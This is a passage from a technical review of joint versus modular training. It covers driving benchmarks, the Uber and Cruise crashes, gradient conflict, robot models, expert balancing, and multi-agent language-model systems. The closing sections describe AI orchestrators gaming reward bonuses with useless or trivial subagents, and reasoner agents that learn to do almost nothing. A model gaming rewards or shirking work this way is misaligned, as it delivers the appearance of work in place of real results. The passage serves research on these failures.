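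Neither study shows that prediction accuracy is useless. The contingency planner drove clearly worse with crude motion rules than with learned predictors, and its driving score held up only until prediction errors reached about 1.3 metres. But these results don't show that the centimetres separating the top entries on prediction leaderboards matter for driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that benchmarks still typically test prediction by itself and assume error-free input from perception.

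### UniAD and PARA-Drive

If each stage's own score is a poor guide, developers can instead train the stages to improve the final plan. The turning point for this approach was UniAD, which won the best-paper award at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. It has recognisable modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion and planning. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how these modules connect through queries instead of boxes and labels. Queries are learned lists of numbers that can carry more detail about an object or a stretch of road. During training, they also carry the plan's gradient back to the earlier modules.

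UniAD therefore keeps the modules and their training objectives, and adds a shared objective. The next section covers whether the gradients from these objectives conflict.

UniAD still arranges its modules in a hierarchy, so later modules depend on the output of earlier ones. PARA-Drive (2024) removed that dependence. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes PARA-Drive as a fully parallel version of the same idea, in which all the tasks work from one shared bird's-eye view of the scene. A tracking error therefore can't pass from one module to the next, though an error in the shared view can still affect every task. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), PARA-Drive's developers reached this design after broadly exploring ways to connect the modules.

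As with the delivery robot, joint training makes it harder to tell which module is responsible for a good result. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that failures can also be harder to debug than in a modular system.

### Doubts about open-loop tests

UniAD's developers judged its planning in open loop, mainly by L2 error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A planner can score well on this test without interpreting the scene, because a car moving at a steady speed usually keeps doing so. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best L2 scores of its time.

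Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven systems that had both an L2 error and a driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, with an error of 0.92 metres. Lower error tended to go with a higher driving score, but the rank correlation of −0.36 (on a scale from −1 to 1) is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems.

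A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, scores whether a plan is safe and useful instead of how closely it copies a human:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and Bench2Drive was 0.90, but the formula penalizes overcautious driving only lightly. A plan that makes only half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect still scores (5 + 2 + 2.5)/12 = 0.79. Wang and colleagues use this leniency to explain why SafeDrive, which had the best safety marks of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly. The explanation is doubtful, because the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

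### Rewarding the plan instead of the drive

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a planner on an open-loop score, which a correlation between published systems can't show. Their experiment is the most direct test in driving of whether raising a local reward can lower the global one. They trained a published end-to-end planner to imitate human driving in a new city, then added reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The first scored the whole planned path. The second scored what happened when the car repeatedly carried out the start of each plan, and also rewarded human-like changes of speed.

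| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published planner | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Plus imitation | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 |
| Plus imitation, rewarded for the plan | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 |
| Plus imitation, rewarded for the drive | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 |

Rewarding the plan produced the best open-loop score but the worst driving. The cause seems to be that the reward measured the whole plan, while the car drives only the first half-second or so before making a new one. After imitation, the planner tended to begin each plan 0.64 metres per second faster than the car was going. This hardly affects the open-loop score, since speeding up the first part of a human path by 1 metre per second changed it by less than 0.001. But the car replans from its new, higher speed, so the error repeats. Seven plans that each added 0.7 metres per second would make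 the car almost 5 metres per second faster within four seconds, if nothing slowed it.

Rewarding the plan left this fault in place (the excess was 0.70 afterwards), while rewarding the drive removed it. This explains why rewarding the drive worked, but only partly explains why rewarding the plan made things worse, since the fault was nearly as large before. The closed-loop test had 90 four-second events, so the drop from 84.4% to 78.1% is about six events. The published planner had already failed in open loop on half of the 90 events.

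When the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM's data, rewarding the plan raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. Because the conflict appeared in only one of the two settings, an engineer would have to run the closed-loop test to find out whether it occurs in a given setting.

### Which design drives better?

Closed-loop results have improved quickly. *nuCarla* (2025) gives success rates on 220 short routes of 16.36% for Bench2Drive's version of UniAD and 15.00% for its version of VAD, a similar system. Wang and colleagues list newer end-to-end systems at around 70%, including SparseDriveV2 at 70.0% and DiffRefiner at 71.4%. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that its system, after reinforcement learning in closed loop, reached a still higher success rate, above those of the strong systems it was compared with. On much longer CARLA routes, *CLEAR* found that every earlier method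 it tested failed on every route, and that the same training brought large gains.

These scores also depend on software outside the driving model. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignores the model's own steering and aims at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. They switched this behaviour off and retested two models on ten routes:

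| Driver | Score with the standard controller | Score when the model steers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| No sensors, constant speed | 48.57 | – |

UniAD's success rate fell to zero. The controller had been compensating for a weak planner, which could not be seen from the combined score. A program that ignored its surroundings and followed the route at 5 metres per second came within five points of both models. Correcting the route signals as well raised UniAD to 26.06 and VAD to 59.32. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD handled perception and prediction well, but its planning module made little use of the results. If so, connecting the modules and training them together did not ensure that the planner relied on the others.

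The benchmark's comfort score had a simpler fault. It divided each drive into one-second pieces and counted how many were smooth, so every second that a stuck car stood still counted as smooth. Across eight models, comfort scores correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. A corrected version that counts distance instead of time reduced the correlation to 0.06.

Most systems on Bench2Drive are end-to-end, so their progress is weak evidence of how modular systems would do. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular and hybrid entries fell behind end-to-end ones on an earlier CARLA leaderboard with long routes, but there were few entries and all scored very low. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in an open-loop test on recordings from their own car. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 0.880, close to the human driver's 0.913, while 13 published end-to-end planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782.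 Nine of the 13 often planned a path into a stopped car ahead as a queue began to move.

That comparison favours PDM-Closed, because the score measures progress relative to PDM-Closed itself. The end-to-end planners had also never trained on data from this car or city. A fair test would give both designs the same sensors, training data and routes, and would count a real detector's errors against the rule-based planner, but none of these comparisons does all of this.

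### What Tesla, Mobileye and Waymo argue

The companies that build self-driving systems disagree about which design is better, and each has a commercial interest in the one it sells. None of them supports its argument with a controlled comparison of the designs.

Tesla favours end-to-end learning, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, explained why in October 2025. It trains a network that turns camera images and other inputs into driving commands, with gradients flowing from the commands back to the sensors. He argues that engineers cannot write down every trade-off, such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He also argues that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information. In his example, some birds on the road are about to cross and others intend to stay, but a list of objects has no obvious place to record the difference.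 The network can still produce outputs that engineers can inspect, such as a 3D map.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, defends what it calls a compound AI system, in which learned modules work alongside engineered ones. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argue that a system trained to copy drivers may learn common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, and fail to learn rare but correct behaviour. They also want separate subsystems that use different sensors, so that one can catch another's errors, and explicit rules for keeping a safe distance.

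Waymo combines elements of modular and end-to-end design. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large model that Waymo can train end to end but that also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer on the car checks the proposed path before the car drives it, and another model, the Critic, identifies poor driving in recorded and simulated trips. Waymo therefore trains its modules for a shared purpose but uses separate systems to check their work.

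### Uber's crash in Tempe

In two well-documented road crashes, parts of the driving system worked against each other. Engineers had designed the conflicting functions, and no training process had taught one module to raise its score at another's expense.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

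These changes mattered because the software used an object's label to predict its path. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions in its prediction. It also treated an unknown object as standing still. As a result, the car kept detecting Herzberg but repeatedly failed to account for her steady movement into its lane.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It applied a rule called action suppression, which held back emergency braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the rule because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car covered roughly 18 metres during that second. By then it was too late to avoid the collision, and the design did not permit emergency braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alarm and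 began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the self-driving system was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no arbiter to determine which system took priority if both sent commands to the brakes. Volvo later ran its own simulations of 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

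The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's poor safety management. Uber later removed action suppression and arranged for Volvo's braking system to stay on during self-driving. An end-to-end system would not have had a one-second rule, but it could have learned a similar hesitation if it had been trained with heavy penalties for needless braking. That hesitation would have been harder to find, because the investigators relied on a record of what each stage of Uber's system had concluded and when.

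### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had failed to track the pedestrian accurately after the first collision and had mistaken the second for a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact so that it would not block the road or cause another crash. If the software had identified a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was.

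The pullover function worked as designed for a minor side impact. It had no check of its own for a person under the car, so mislabeling the collision as a side impact was enough to make the car pull over and injure the person further. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

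## Does training all the modules together remove the conflict?

Joint training seems to remove conflicts between separately designed modules, such as those in the Uber and Cruise cars. If developers reward only the final result, the modules have no local rewards that could conflict.

But developers of large systems rarely train on the final result alone. They usually combine several losses (scores that training tries to lower). UniAD, for example, has losses for tracking and mapping as well as for its plan. A weight that affects several losses gets a gradient from each one, and these gradients may push it in opposite directions. Joint training can therefore shift the conflict from the modules' separate rewards to the weights they share, without removing it.

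### When gradients conflict

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Suppose two tasks share two weights, and each gradient points in the direction that improves its task fastest. Task 1's gradient is (1, 0), so task 1 improves when the first weight rises. Task 2's gradient is (−2.4, 1.8), so task 2 improves when the first weight falls and the second rises.

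The dot product of two gradients comes from multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Here it is 1 × (−2.4) + 0 × 1.8 = −2.4, and a negative dot product means the gradients conflict. The dot product of a small training step and a task's gradient also shows roughly how much the step helps or harms the task.

Ordinary training adds the two gradients and steps in the direction (−1.4, 1.8), which harms task 1. Before adding the gradients, Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes from each one the part that opposes the other. The 9 below is the squared length of task 2's gradient.

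Task 1: (1, 0) + (2.4/9) × (−2.4, 1.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

Task 2: (−2.4, 1.8) + 2.4 × (1, 0) = (0, 1.8)

The adjusted gradients add up to (0.36, 2.28), which helps both tasks.

| Method | Step | Effect on task 1 | Effect on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1.4, 1.8) | −1.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| PCGrad | (0.36, 2.28) | 0.36 | 3.24 | 3.6 |

PCGrad's step is about as long as the plain sum's but has a smaller total benefit, so a developer who cares only about the total should prefer the plain sum, at least for small steps. Yu and colleagues accept this, and write that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the gradients predict. For two tasks, they proved that under such conditions PCGrad does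 at least as well as the plain sum on the total loss, provided the step is large enough. In their experiments, PCGrad improved results on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks by more than 30 percentage points.

### Does removing the conflict help?

Later comparisons were less favourable. With three or more tasks, removing a gradient's conflict with one task can leave or create a conflict with another. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) predicts that this will happen more often as tasks are added. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that the conflicting part of a gradient is sometimes worth keeping.

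A simpler remedy is to give some losses more weight than others. In the example, tripling task 1's gradient before adding the two gives (0.6, 1.8), which also helps both tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes two comparisons from 2022 in which a weighted sum did as well as the specialised methods. One used carefully tuned weights, and the other added standard techniques against overfitting.

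*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tested the underlying assumption by counting how many pairs of gradients conflicted during each pass through the training data. The amount of conflict did not correlate well with the model's performance. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports that methods for resolving conflicts, such as PCGrad, can make performance worse. Researchers still use conflict resolution, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies it to language models trained on several languages.

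A negative dot product is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Better evidence would be a task that does worse under joint training than alone, even with different weights. As with an arbiter, someone still has to choose the weights.

### A robot that picked up the wrong object

The gradient from the final output can damage an upstream module. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, found this in its vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The largest module, the backbone, is a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text from the web. A smaller module, the action expert, reads the backbone's internal state and produces smooth movements.

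The backbone has already been trained on many photographs and captions, while the action expert starts with random weights. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that letting the action expert's gradients into the backbone slowed training and made robots worse at following instructions. When they told a robot running their company's earlier model, π0, to put a spoon in a bin, it grasped a piece of trash instead. The likely reason is that these gradients adapt the backbone to the action expert in its current state, and early in training the action expert has learned very little.

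Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but the backbone had never learned from robots, and the frozen version scored 0%. Freezing suits Kimi K2.5's subagents because they can already do their jobs. Driess and colleagues instead use a method they call knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's gradient from reaching the backbone and gives the backbone its own loss. The backbone learns to predict the robot's movements as tokens, the units in which language models read and write, and continues to train on general images and text. Blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone learns about movement another way. Otherwise, its internal state may lack information that the action expert needs.

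The robot could use the backbone's movement tokens directly, but generating them is slow. π0-FAST, which works this way, takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. With knowledge insulation, the tokens are used only for training, and the action expert controls the robot.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level of performance. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation for training, but needing fewer steps saves much more than that. Blocking the gradient may not account for the whole difference, because π0 also lacked the movement tokens. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST. Each score has a margin of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance.

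A fairer comparison is with a model that keeps the movement tokens and lets the gradient through. That model did well at clearing a table when it trained on one type of robot, but it completed less of the task after training on many types. It also had trouble following instructions when putting objects in a drawer. Adding general images and text to the training could restore instruction-following without blocking the gradient, so insulation is one of at least two remedies. The real-world tests had only ten attempts per task for each model.

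Other developers have since adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because training the backbone directly on the movement loss made the backbone's internal representations less reliable. *FineART* (2026), a model for two-armed robots, also uses it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it among current design refinements.

### Spreading work among experts

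Many large language models contain mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. According to the specification page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that model chooses 6 of 384 experts for each token and also uses one that is always active.

If developers train the model only to predict text, the router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router sends them still more tokens. The others barely learn, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers have long countered this with a balancing loss, an early form of which appears in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). The usual version is

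total loss = text loss + α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that go to an expert, and P is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, the part multiplied by α is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it sends everything to one. The number α sets how much balance matters.

Splitting every batch of text evenly among the experts can make poor use of their specialties. If a batch is all computer code, the model may predict it best by sending most of it to the experts that are good at code, but the balancing loss pushes the router to spread it more evenly. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two aims that the loss combines. The loss is meant to keep experts from going untrained and to keep the hardware evenly loaded, though the second aim may not improve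 the model's predictions.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the balancing loss and gave each expert a bias, a number added to that expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each batch, the program lowers the bias of overused experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. These adjustments add no gradient to the model's training.

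In a model with 1 billion weights, perplexity fell from 9.56 to 9.50 (lower means better text prediction). The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above an equal share to 4% above. The bias still diverts tokens from experts the router would otherwise have chosen, so balance may have a drawback.

DeepSeek, where Wang and colleagues developed the method, then tried it on a model with 228.7 billion weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives gains from 70.7 to 74.5 on the GSM8K maths test and from 40.2 to 46.3 on a coding test, but a drop from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the report's control experiment, on models with 1 billion weights, the text loss was 2.258 with a balancing loss applied to each sequence of text, and 2.253 with either the biases or a balancing loss applied to a whole batch. The gain apparently came from requiring balance over more varied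 text, and removing the balancing gradient added nothing measurable.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Demons in the Detail* with a larger set of models. Common training software splits each batch among many chips and enforces balance among the experts within each piece, which often contains only one kind of text. Qiu and colleagues instead counted the tokens sent to each expert across the whole batch. The table shows results for a model with 3.4 billion weights.

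| Balancing method | Sequences that must balance together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 13.57 |
| Loss | 512 | 8.038 | 15.31 |
| Biases | 4 | 8.521 | 12.43 |
| Biases | 512 | 8.080 | 14.18 |

Widening the scope helped both methods, and the balancing loss did slightly better than the biases at either scope. To check whether the benefit came from counting more tokens, the researchers measured balance on a small random sample from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch, so the variety of the text mattered more than the number of tokens. In a model with 15 billion weights, the wider scope raised the GSM8K score from 48.07 to 54.28. The experts also began to specialise by subject, which they had hardly done before.

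The remaining conflict appears to be small if developers tune the balancing sensibly. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 language models and found that a wide range of balancing settings gave nearly the same quality. The worst setting combined a very weak balancing loss with no biases. Biases could also reduce quality in models with 512 or more experts, perhaps because steps of 0.001 are too coarse when each expert's share is so small.

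Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, kept a balancing loss but based it on a running average of the router's probabilities, so no single batch has to be balanced. They report that this worked better than either the usual loss or the biases. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V4 model as still combining biases with a small balancing loss for each sequence.

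### How much data does end-to-end training need?

Another objection is that end-to-end training may need far too much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, made this argument about self-driving cars, where failures must be extremely rare. If a system fails once in a billion trials, developers need on the order of a billion trials to confirm that rate, and the paper argues that training the system probably takes far more.

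A system with separate parts may avoid this if an accident requires several parts to fail at once. Suppose three parts each fail with probability 10⁻⁶, and earlier failures raise the probability of the next by at most a factor of 1.1. Then

probability that all three fail ≤ 1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

By their formula, about 16 million examples without a failure in any part would establish the 10⁻⁶ figures with 95% confidence. Checking the combined figure directly would take nearly 10¹⁸ examples.

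The weak point is the factor of 1.1. If heavy rain can make both the camera and the radar fail, so that the radar fails half the time when the camera does, the chance of both failing is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is only half the risk with the camera alone. The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails when all its parts work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure, but the delivery robot performed worst when both modules scored perfectly.

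Their proof is also about checking a system, and modules can be checked separately even if they were trained together. A car with jointly trained modules could still report the vehicles it detects and have an independent module watch for mistakes, much as Waymo's does. Good benchmark results can't refute the argument either, because benchmarks don't measure failures as rare as one in a billion.

Newer theory gives a lower estimate of how much data training requires. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer by applying one rule many times. If the training data include every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. If the data include only the final answer, the number can grow, but at most in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. A 1,000-step task might then need up to 1,000 times as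 many examples.

Computing time may be a harder limit. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that, for some simple models, learning from final answers alone is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even though learning each step is easy. But end-to-end learning can also be easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that are hard to tell apart one step at a time but all give the same answer after two steps, so end-to-end learning needs no examples.

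### Modules that stop each other learning

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, warned that jointly trained modules may fail to learn because each depends on others that have not learned yet. He built a tiny module that had to pass the numbers 1 to 10 through a four-unit bottleneck and reproduce them. One module was easy to train, but when he stacked several and trained them together, each extra module multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs failed even after a billion gradient calculations.

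He then added these modules to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network alone reached about 99.3% accuracy. With two modules on top, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise every digit, and with four, no part of the network learned.

His last experiment paired a world model with a planner that chose five moves for a robot. Each module learned easily if the other was already working. When both learned together, the robot reached the goal in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, it settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties but gave the world model little chance to learn about the rest of the map.

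Glasmachers called his examples contrived and left open whether real systems would reach these limits soon. Later work on large models showed that adding modules need not make joint training exponentially harder. Li and colleagues trained models with up to 1,024 experts per layer, and text prediction kept improving as they added experts. This does not directly test his claim, because experts work side by side, while his modules formed a chain. Unlike his chain, layers of experts also add their output to their input, so information and gradients can get past an expert that has learned nothing.

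Milder versions of the problem remain. Without balancing, many experts get too few tokens to learn from, and an untrained action expert can damage a backbone that already works. In both cases, developers got better results by adding a training signal besides the loss on the final output.

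## How do the parts of a language-model system game or neglect their jobs?

The parts of a language-model system pass text to one another, unlike the last section's modules, which passed numbers. The orchestrator writes requests to subagents. Each subagent usually sees only its own request, works in a separate conversation and sends back a report. Different models can fill these roles, as when a strong model delegates to a cheaper one, or one model can fill them all with different instructions for each.

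With separate weights, a developer can reward one role and leave the other unchanged. With shared weights, training that changes the model's behaviour as an orchestrator can also change its behaviour as a subagent. Each role still has its own incentives, because training reinforces whatever text earned a reward in that role. (A later section covers separate rewards for a single model's reasoning and its final answer.)

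### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

The clearest public account of training an orchestrator is Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report from February. It gives the reward as a sum of three terms:

orchestrator's reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The other two are the bonuses from the first section, r_parallel for starting subagents and r_finish for the share of subtasks they finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each bonus counts.

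The first bonus is meant to prevent "serial collapse", Moonshot's name for an orchestrator doing everything itself, and the second to prevent spurious parallelism. To see how both problems can arise, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each bonus is worth up to 0.2.

| Orchestrator's behaviour | Chance of a correct answer | Reward without bonuses | With the first bonus | With both bonuses |
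|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delegates clumsily | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Starts subagents that finish nothing | 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hands out trivial subtasks | 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Delegates well | 80% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Without bonuses, an orchestrator that works alone loses reward when it first tries to delegate, so it may never practise enough to do it well. The first bonus makes clumsy delegation earn more reward than working alone, but starting useless subagents earns even more. The second bonus removes that advantage but doesn't discourage trivial subtasks, because a subagent can finish those every time.

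Moonshot phased out both bonuses so that the final orchestrator would optimize only for the overall result. In the example, the orchestrator then earns no more from trivial subtasks than from working alone, and it still earns 0.8 from good delegation. If the bonuses disappear before the orchestrator can delegate well, it may go back to working alone, a risk that Zhang's survey also describes.

### Counting the slowest subagent

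Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's "critical steps", a measure of how long a task takes when subagents work at the same time:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps taken by the slowest subagent)

Suppose a task needs 30 steps of searching, and the orchestrator uses one step to start its subagents.

| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
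| Orchestrator works alone | 30 | 30 |
| Three subagents take 4, 6 and 20 steps | 31 | 21 |
| Three subagents take 10 steps each | 31 | 11 |
| The same, plus five useless subagents that take 1 step each | 36 | 11 |

A limit on critical steps favours dividing the work evenly. Extra subagents help only if they shorten the longest branch. But the measure does not penalise the five useless subagents in the last row, since they finish before the others, even though they cost money to run.

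The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote prompts for tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as broad searches, several lines of reasoning, or work on many files. The prompts did not include instructions for the orchestrator to use subagents.

### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot froze the subagents partly because of the credit-assignment problem and partly because training both roles together can be unstable. A frozen subagent's report is much like a web page to the orchestrator, because both are outside information that training does not try to improve. To save computing time, Moonshot started with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

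However, frozen subagents can't learn to write better reports or adapt to the orchestrator's requests. The orchestrator can only learn to make better use of them as they are.

On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison doesn't show how much any bonus or the freezing contributed. In its account of the reward, Moonshot doesn't give the values of the two weights or say how often spurious parallelism occurred. Zhang adds that the report omits the schedule for reducing the weights and doesn't describe the data and comparison experiments in enough detail for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot calls the first bonus an "instantiation reward", but Zhang describes it as a reward for genuine speedup, which would be harder to collect with useless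 subagents.

### Lazy agents in ReMA

When developers train both roles in a two-part system, one can learn to do almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a system for solving maths problems. A meta-thinker plans the solution and monitors progress, and a reasoner does the calculations and proofs. They take turns, share one set of weights and receive the same reward, which depends only on the final answer.

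The researchers measured how much each turn influenced the next. They blocked the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text, to everything written in one turn, then calculated how much this changed its predictions for the next turn. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is also the basis of the PKL score for car detectors.

Before training, the meta-thinker and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinker's grew. The reasoner often returned a blank, or just summarised or copied what the meta-thinker had written.

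Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training method, a version of GRPO, weights turns. GRPO makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. ReMA's version also divides each turn's effect on training by the number of turns in the attempt, to prevent longer attempts from counting for more. If one attempt reaches the right answer in 2 turns and another in 6, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Training then reinforces each choice in the short attempt three times as strongly, if the turns are otherwise similar. Early in training, attempts with a lazy reasoner tended to be shorter, so this weighting favoured laziness.

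The same arithmetic should discourage laziness when the answer is wrong, because training then penalises each choice more in a short attempt than in a long one. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are penalised less, but their theorem implies the opposite. The explanation therefore works best for problems the system can solve even when the reasoner does little.

The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for a model with 7 billion weights.

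| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained as ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained as ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the researchers' repair | 78.4 |

Training both roles achieved almost nothing on this test. The first three scores differ by at most six problems, which is too few to show that training did harm or that the prompt helped. The repaired version solved 20 more problems than ReMA. Across seven maths tests, ReMA's two roles averaged 52.0, worse than the 55.1 of a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO. The repaired version, which dealt with the laziness, averaged 58.4.

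The repair stops dividing by the number of turns, rewards turns according to their influence, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. Restarts address a problem created by more active agents, whose longer exchanges give an early mistake more chances to mislead later turns. On a set of olympiad problems, the full repair scored 52.3. The score fell to 47.9 with the division restored, to 45.3 without the reward for influence, and to 50.6 without restarts.

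Rewarding influence is risky because a confident mistake can influence the next turn as much as a useful calculation can. The reward for the final answer limits this risk, but only if the mistake makes the answer wrong.

### When a shared reward is enough

ReMA's roles always received the same reward, so their rewards could not conflict. But a shared reward discourages laziness only to the extent that laziness lowers that reward, and the reasoner has little to add when the meta-thinker can solve a problem alone.

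Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, studied a task in which every agent's contribution was essential. They gave four copies of a small language model one private number each, and the team succeeded if any copy returned all four numbers in order. The copies had no assigned roles or orchestrator and could decide for themselves when to send and read messages. The reward was

team reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

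where success is 1 or 0. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, and a team that fails earns 0 however little it writes. This gives the team a reason to avoid unnecessary messages but no reason to give up early.

Teams trained on this reward succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers instead rewarded each copy only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%. A copy's message helped only its teammates, so training did not reward it for sending one. More and more copies waited to read the others' numbers first, and many stopped sending their own. This happened even though all the copies had the same weights.

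Separate rewards did no such harm in a second task, where copies searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Teams succeeded about as often with separate rewards as with shared ones. Each copy could find the exit alone, and other copies' messages helped it earn its own reward. The success rate fell by 19 percentage points when the researchers trained a team without messages.

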